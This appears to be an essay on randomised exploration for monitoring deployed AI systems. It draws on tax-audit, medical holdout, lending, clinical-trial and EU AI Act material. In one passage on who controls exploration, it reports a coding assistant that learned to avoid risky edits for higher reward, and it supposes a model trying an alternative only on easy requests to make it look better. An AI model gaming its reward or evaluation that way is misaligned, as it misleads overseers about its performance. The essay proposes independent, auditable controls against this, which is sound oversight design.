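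Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single audit programme could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment across the whole pool of returns. They simulated this using data from real random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year later.

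| Method | Revenue found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found under $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy choice | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Partly random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Partly random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
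| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy choice did well on revenue because the returns varied so much from year to year that the algorithm kept learning without any built-in exploration. But it gave a badly biased estimate for taxpayers as a whole. An agency that looked only at revenue would have seen no reason to explore. Making about a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias by more than half. It also reduced revenue by about 5%, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

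Henderson and colleagues' Adaptive Bin Sampling sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It picks groups with higher predictions more often, then chooses a return at random from the selected group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate. Giving each group a minimum chance of being picked, a kind of probability floor, makes the estimate more stable.

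Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. In this simulation, though, its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with 10% for the partly random method with a model. An overseer of an AI system might use the model's estimate and check it against the random cases, while accepting that the model could be wrong in ways that a small sample would miss.

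Random tax audits burden taxpayers much as AI exploration burdens users. Under fully random selection, more than half of the audits found almost nothing, so many honest people went through an audit only to provide data. The IRS has been reducing its random sample and faces pressure to cut it further.

US government guidance in 2018 directed agencies to estimate improper payments with a margin of error of 3% or less at 95% confidence. Later guidance gave them more discretion. An AI regulator could likewise set the precision it needs and let developers find the most efficient way to reach it. Small and large companies would then not have to explore with the same share of their traffic.

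### Holding some patients back from a risk score

Hospitals use risk scores to decide who needs preventive treatment, but using a score successfully makes it harder to update. Suppose a score correctly identifies women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and doctors give them aspirin. Fewer of them develop the condition. A new score trained on these records would underestimate the danger of their risk factors, and doctors who relied on it might stop giving aspirin to women who need it.

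*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding a predictive model's score from a random group of patients, whose doctors would still follow ordinary best practice. The next version of the score would learn from this group, because the old score would not have affected their outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because the score influenced who went untreated.

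For N patients in total and a holdout group of n, the expected cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without the score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n people. A larger holdout group leaves more patients without the score but makes the score better for everyone else.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with a score that is updated every five years in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year. Using synthetic data, they estimate that the best holdout group contains 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method gives 13,313, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years barely changes, from 8,172 to 8,164, so a hospital system wouldn't need to know the ideal size precisely. They also find that a group that is too large is generally safer than one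 that is too small, because a poorly trained score affects everyone who receives it.

This is a proposal, and whether it is ethical depends on how much the score matters. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving every patient the score can leave all of them with a worse one. But they accept that a holdout group can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without the score.

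For an AI assistant, a holdout could keep 1% of users on an older version for three months. Unlike randomly assigning a version before each conversation, this would reveal effects that build up over time, such as growing reliance on a flattering assistant. But it would place the whole burden on the same people, so the developer could choose a new group each quarter. The developer would also have to end the holdout early if the newer version fixed a dangerous fault.

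### Approving a few risky cases at random

A lender that refuses everyone below a certain credit score never finds out which of them would have repaid. A payment firm that blocks a suspicious purchase may never learn whether it was genuine. Either could approve a small random share of the cases it would normally refuse, record the probability of approval, and use the results to check its model.

Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 applicants, but approves 200 of them at random for loans of $1,000 (invented figures). If 60 repay nothing, the lender loses $60,000 and learns that about 30% of this group default, with a margin of about 6 percentage points. It could reduce the cost by approving more people just below the cutoff and fewer far below it, as long as it knew each person's chance of being approved. Smaller loans would also cost less, but people may be more likely to repay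 $100 than $1,000, so the results might not apply to full-sized loans.

The lender pays for most of this evidence itself, and most of the people it selects get something they asked for. This is better than exploration that gives users a worse answer, although a loan that someone can't repay may hurt the borrower too. An AI developer could take on some of the burden itself by paying a pharmacist to check exploratory answers about medicines before users see them, or by paying for extra follow-up. The checks would stop some of B's mistakes from reaching users, which would change what the overseer measures, but the developer could still count the mistakes the pharmacist caught.

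### Who controls the exploration

A separate program, not the model that talks to users, should decide at random whether to try B. It should do this before the model responds, and record the odds and the result. Cursor's coding assistant learned to avoid risky edits because avoiding them led to higher reward. A model that could choose when to try B might similarly learn to try it only on easy requests, which would make B look better than it is.

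This separation is practical because the program can run on top of the existing system. Lin and colleagues give this as an advantage of their simpler methods, which are also easy to explain to non-statisticians. An auditor can also check such a program easily. If it gives each of a million conversations a separate 1% chance of being assigned B, it should nearly always assign B between 9,800 and 10,200 times. A count of 8,000 would mean something had interfered with the assignment.

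Developers also need to set the rules for changing or stopping the exploration before the data arrive. Baas and colleagues distinguish changes that researchers plan in advance, together with a matching analysis, from changes they improvise during a trial. Improvised changes can bias the results, and nobody can examine their safeguards beforehand. A developer that ended a comparison as soon as its preferred behaviour moved ahead would have this problem, even if every assignment had been random.

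In Granholm and colleagues' example of such rules, a trial stops when one drug has more than a 99% probability of being best, and drops any drug whose probability falls below 1%. It also stops if there is more than a 90% probability that the remaining drugs' death rates all differ by less than 2.5 percentage points. An overseer could use a rule like this last one to end exploration once any remaining difference was too small to affect a decision. Granholm and colleagues advise testing the rules in simulations first, including some with no real difference between the options.

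The developer needs a separate stopping rule for harm. Suppose A harms two people in 10,000, and the developer plans to use B 10,000 times. It could agree to stop at the sixth case of harm. If B is as safe as A, the developer has less than a 2% chance of stopping by mistake. If B harms ten people in 10,000, it has a 93% chance of stopping before the end, typically after about 6,000 uses.

This protection fails if the harm takes time to appear. If harms took a week to emerge, a system with a million requests a day and a 1% floor would use B another 70,000 times before the first day's harms were known. Granholm and colleagues allow for a similar delay in their trial, which has already assigned treatments to 700 patients by the time it has results for 500. A developer could use B on a small first group and wait for the results before continuing.

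Large trials often have an independent data monitoring committee, which can see the results while the trial is running and recommend stopping. Baas and colleagues also stress the need for firewalls that keep interim results from people who could influence the trial. In an AI company, a product team that saw B falling behind might improve A halfway through the comparison, or press to end it early. An outside board could see the harms in each group while the product team saw only whether the test was still running.

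The board would need the power to switch off the random draw, and it should also be able to end exploration that no longer serves a purpose. Its members' pay should not depend on the product's success. Detailed stopping rules reduce a committee's discretion, which is part of their purpose. Baas and colleagues note that without such rules, committees must improvise judgements about how to weigh benefits against burdens.

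### Competition between developers

A company that knows how to explore well may still decide not to, because its users can leave. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that choose among the same ten options and learn only from their own users. In the simulations, each new user picks the firm with the better average result over its last 100 users. A firm that explores may do worse at first, lose users, and then have less data to improve with, which the paper calls a "death spiral".

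The table shows the exploring firm's share of the next 2,000 users when it competes with a greedy rival. The warm-up is the number of rounds in which each firm can learn before the competition starts.

| Quality of the ten options | Thompson's rule, warm-up of 20 | Thompson's rule, warm-up of 500 | 5% random exploration, warm-up of 20 | 5% random exploration, warm-up of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
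| Many very good or very bad | 31% | 75% | 37% | 44% |
| Spread evenly over a middle range | 44% | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| One good, nine equally mediocre | 68% | 65% | 58% | 61% |

Exploration is harmful when firms start with little data and some options are very bad. In the worst case for Thompson's rule, at least half of the simulations ended with every user at the same firm. A longer warm-up usually helps because the firm does its most damaging exploration before users can compare it with a rival. A firm that enters the market 200 rounds early also does best with Thompson's rule. Exploration is also easier to sustain when users are less demanding. In the hardest setting, a firm using Thompson's rule eventually won 76% of the market when 10% of users chose a firm at random, compared with 30% when none did.

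These firms explore to improve their own products. An overseer's exploration has even less commercial value, because it continues after the firm knows which behaviour users prefer. But it can also reduce performance much less. A 1% floor for B lowers the assistant's success rate from 90% to 89.95%, while an average over 100 conversations varies by about 3 points through chance. Users would be very unlikely to leave because of such a small drop, but they might leave after reading that a company deliberately gives some people lower-rated answers, especially if its competitors don't. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

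### What EU law requires after release

The closest rule in the EU's AI Act is Article 72, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It requires providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Where relevant, providers must also study how a system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the plan for it is part of the system's technical documentation.

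Article 72 does not require a provider to try alternative behaviours. If a hiring system rejected the same kind of applicant every time, its provider could carefully monitor the people it accepted without learning how the rejected ones would have done. The provider might decide it needs a random sample to show that the system is still accurate, but the article leaves that choice to the provider.

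The date from which Article 72's monitoring requirement applies is less clear. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), says it delayed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Another law firm's guide, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, says the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, so Article 72, which is in Chapter IX, would not be delayed. But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the monitoring requirement as in force "with grace period". In practice, the monitoring checks compliance with Chapter III requirements, so providers will have little to check until those apply.

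The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers to list each behaviour their system has stopped using, how recent their data on it are, and the probability that the system will try it. A regulator could then see where evidence is missing without requiring every provider to explore.
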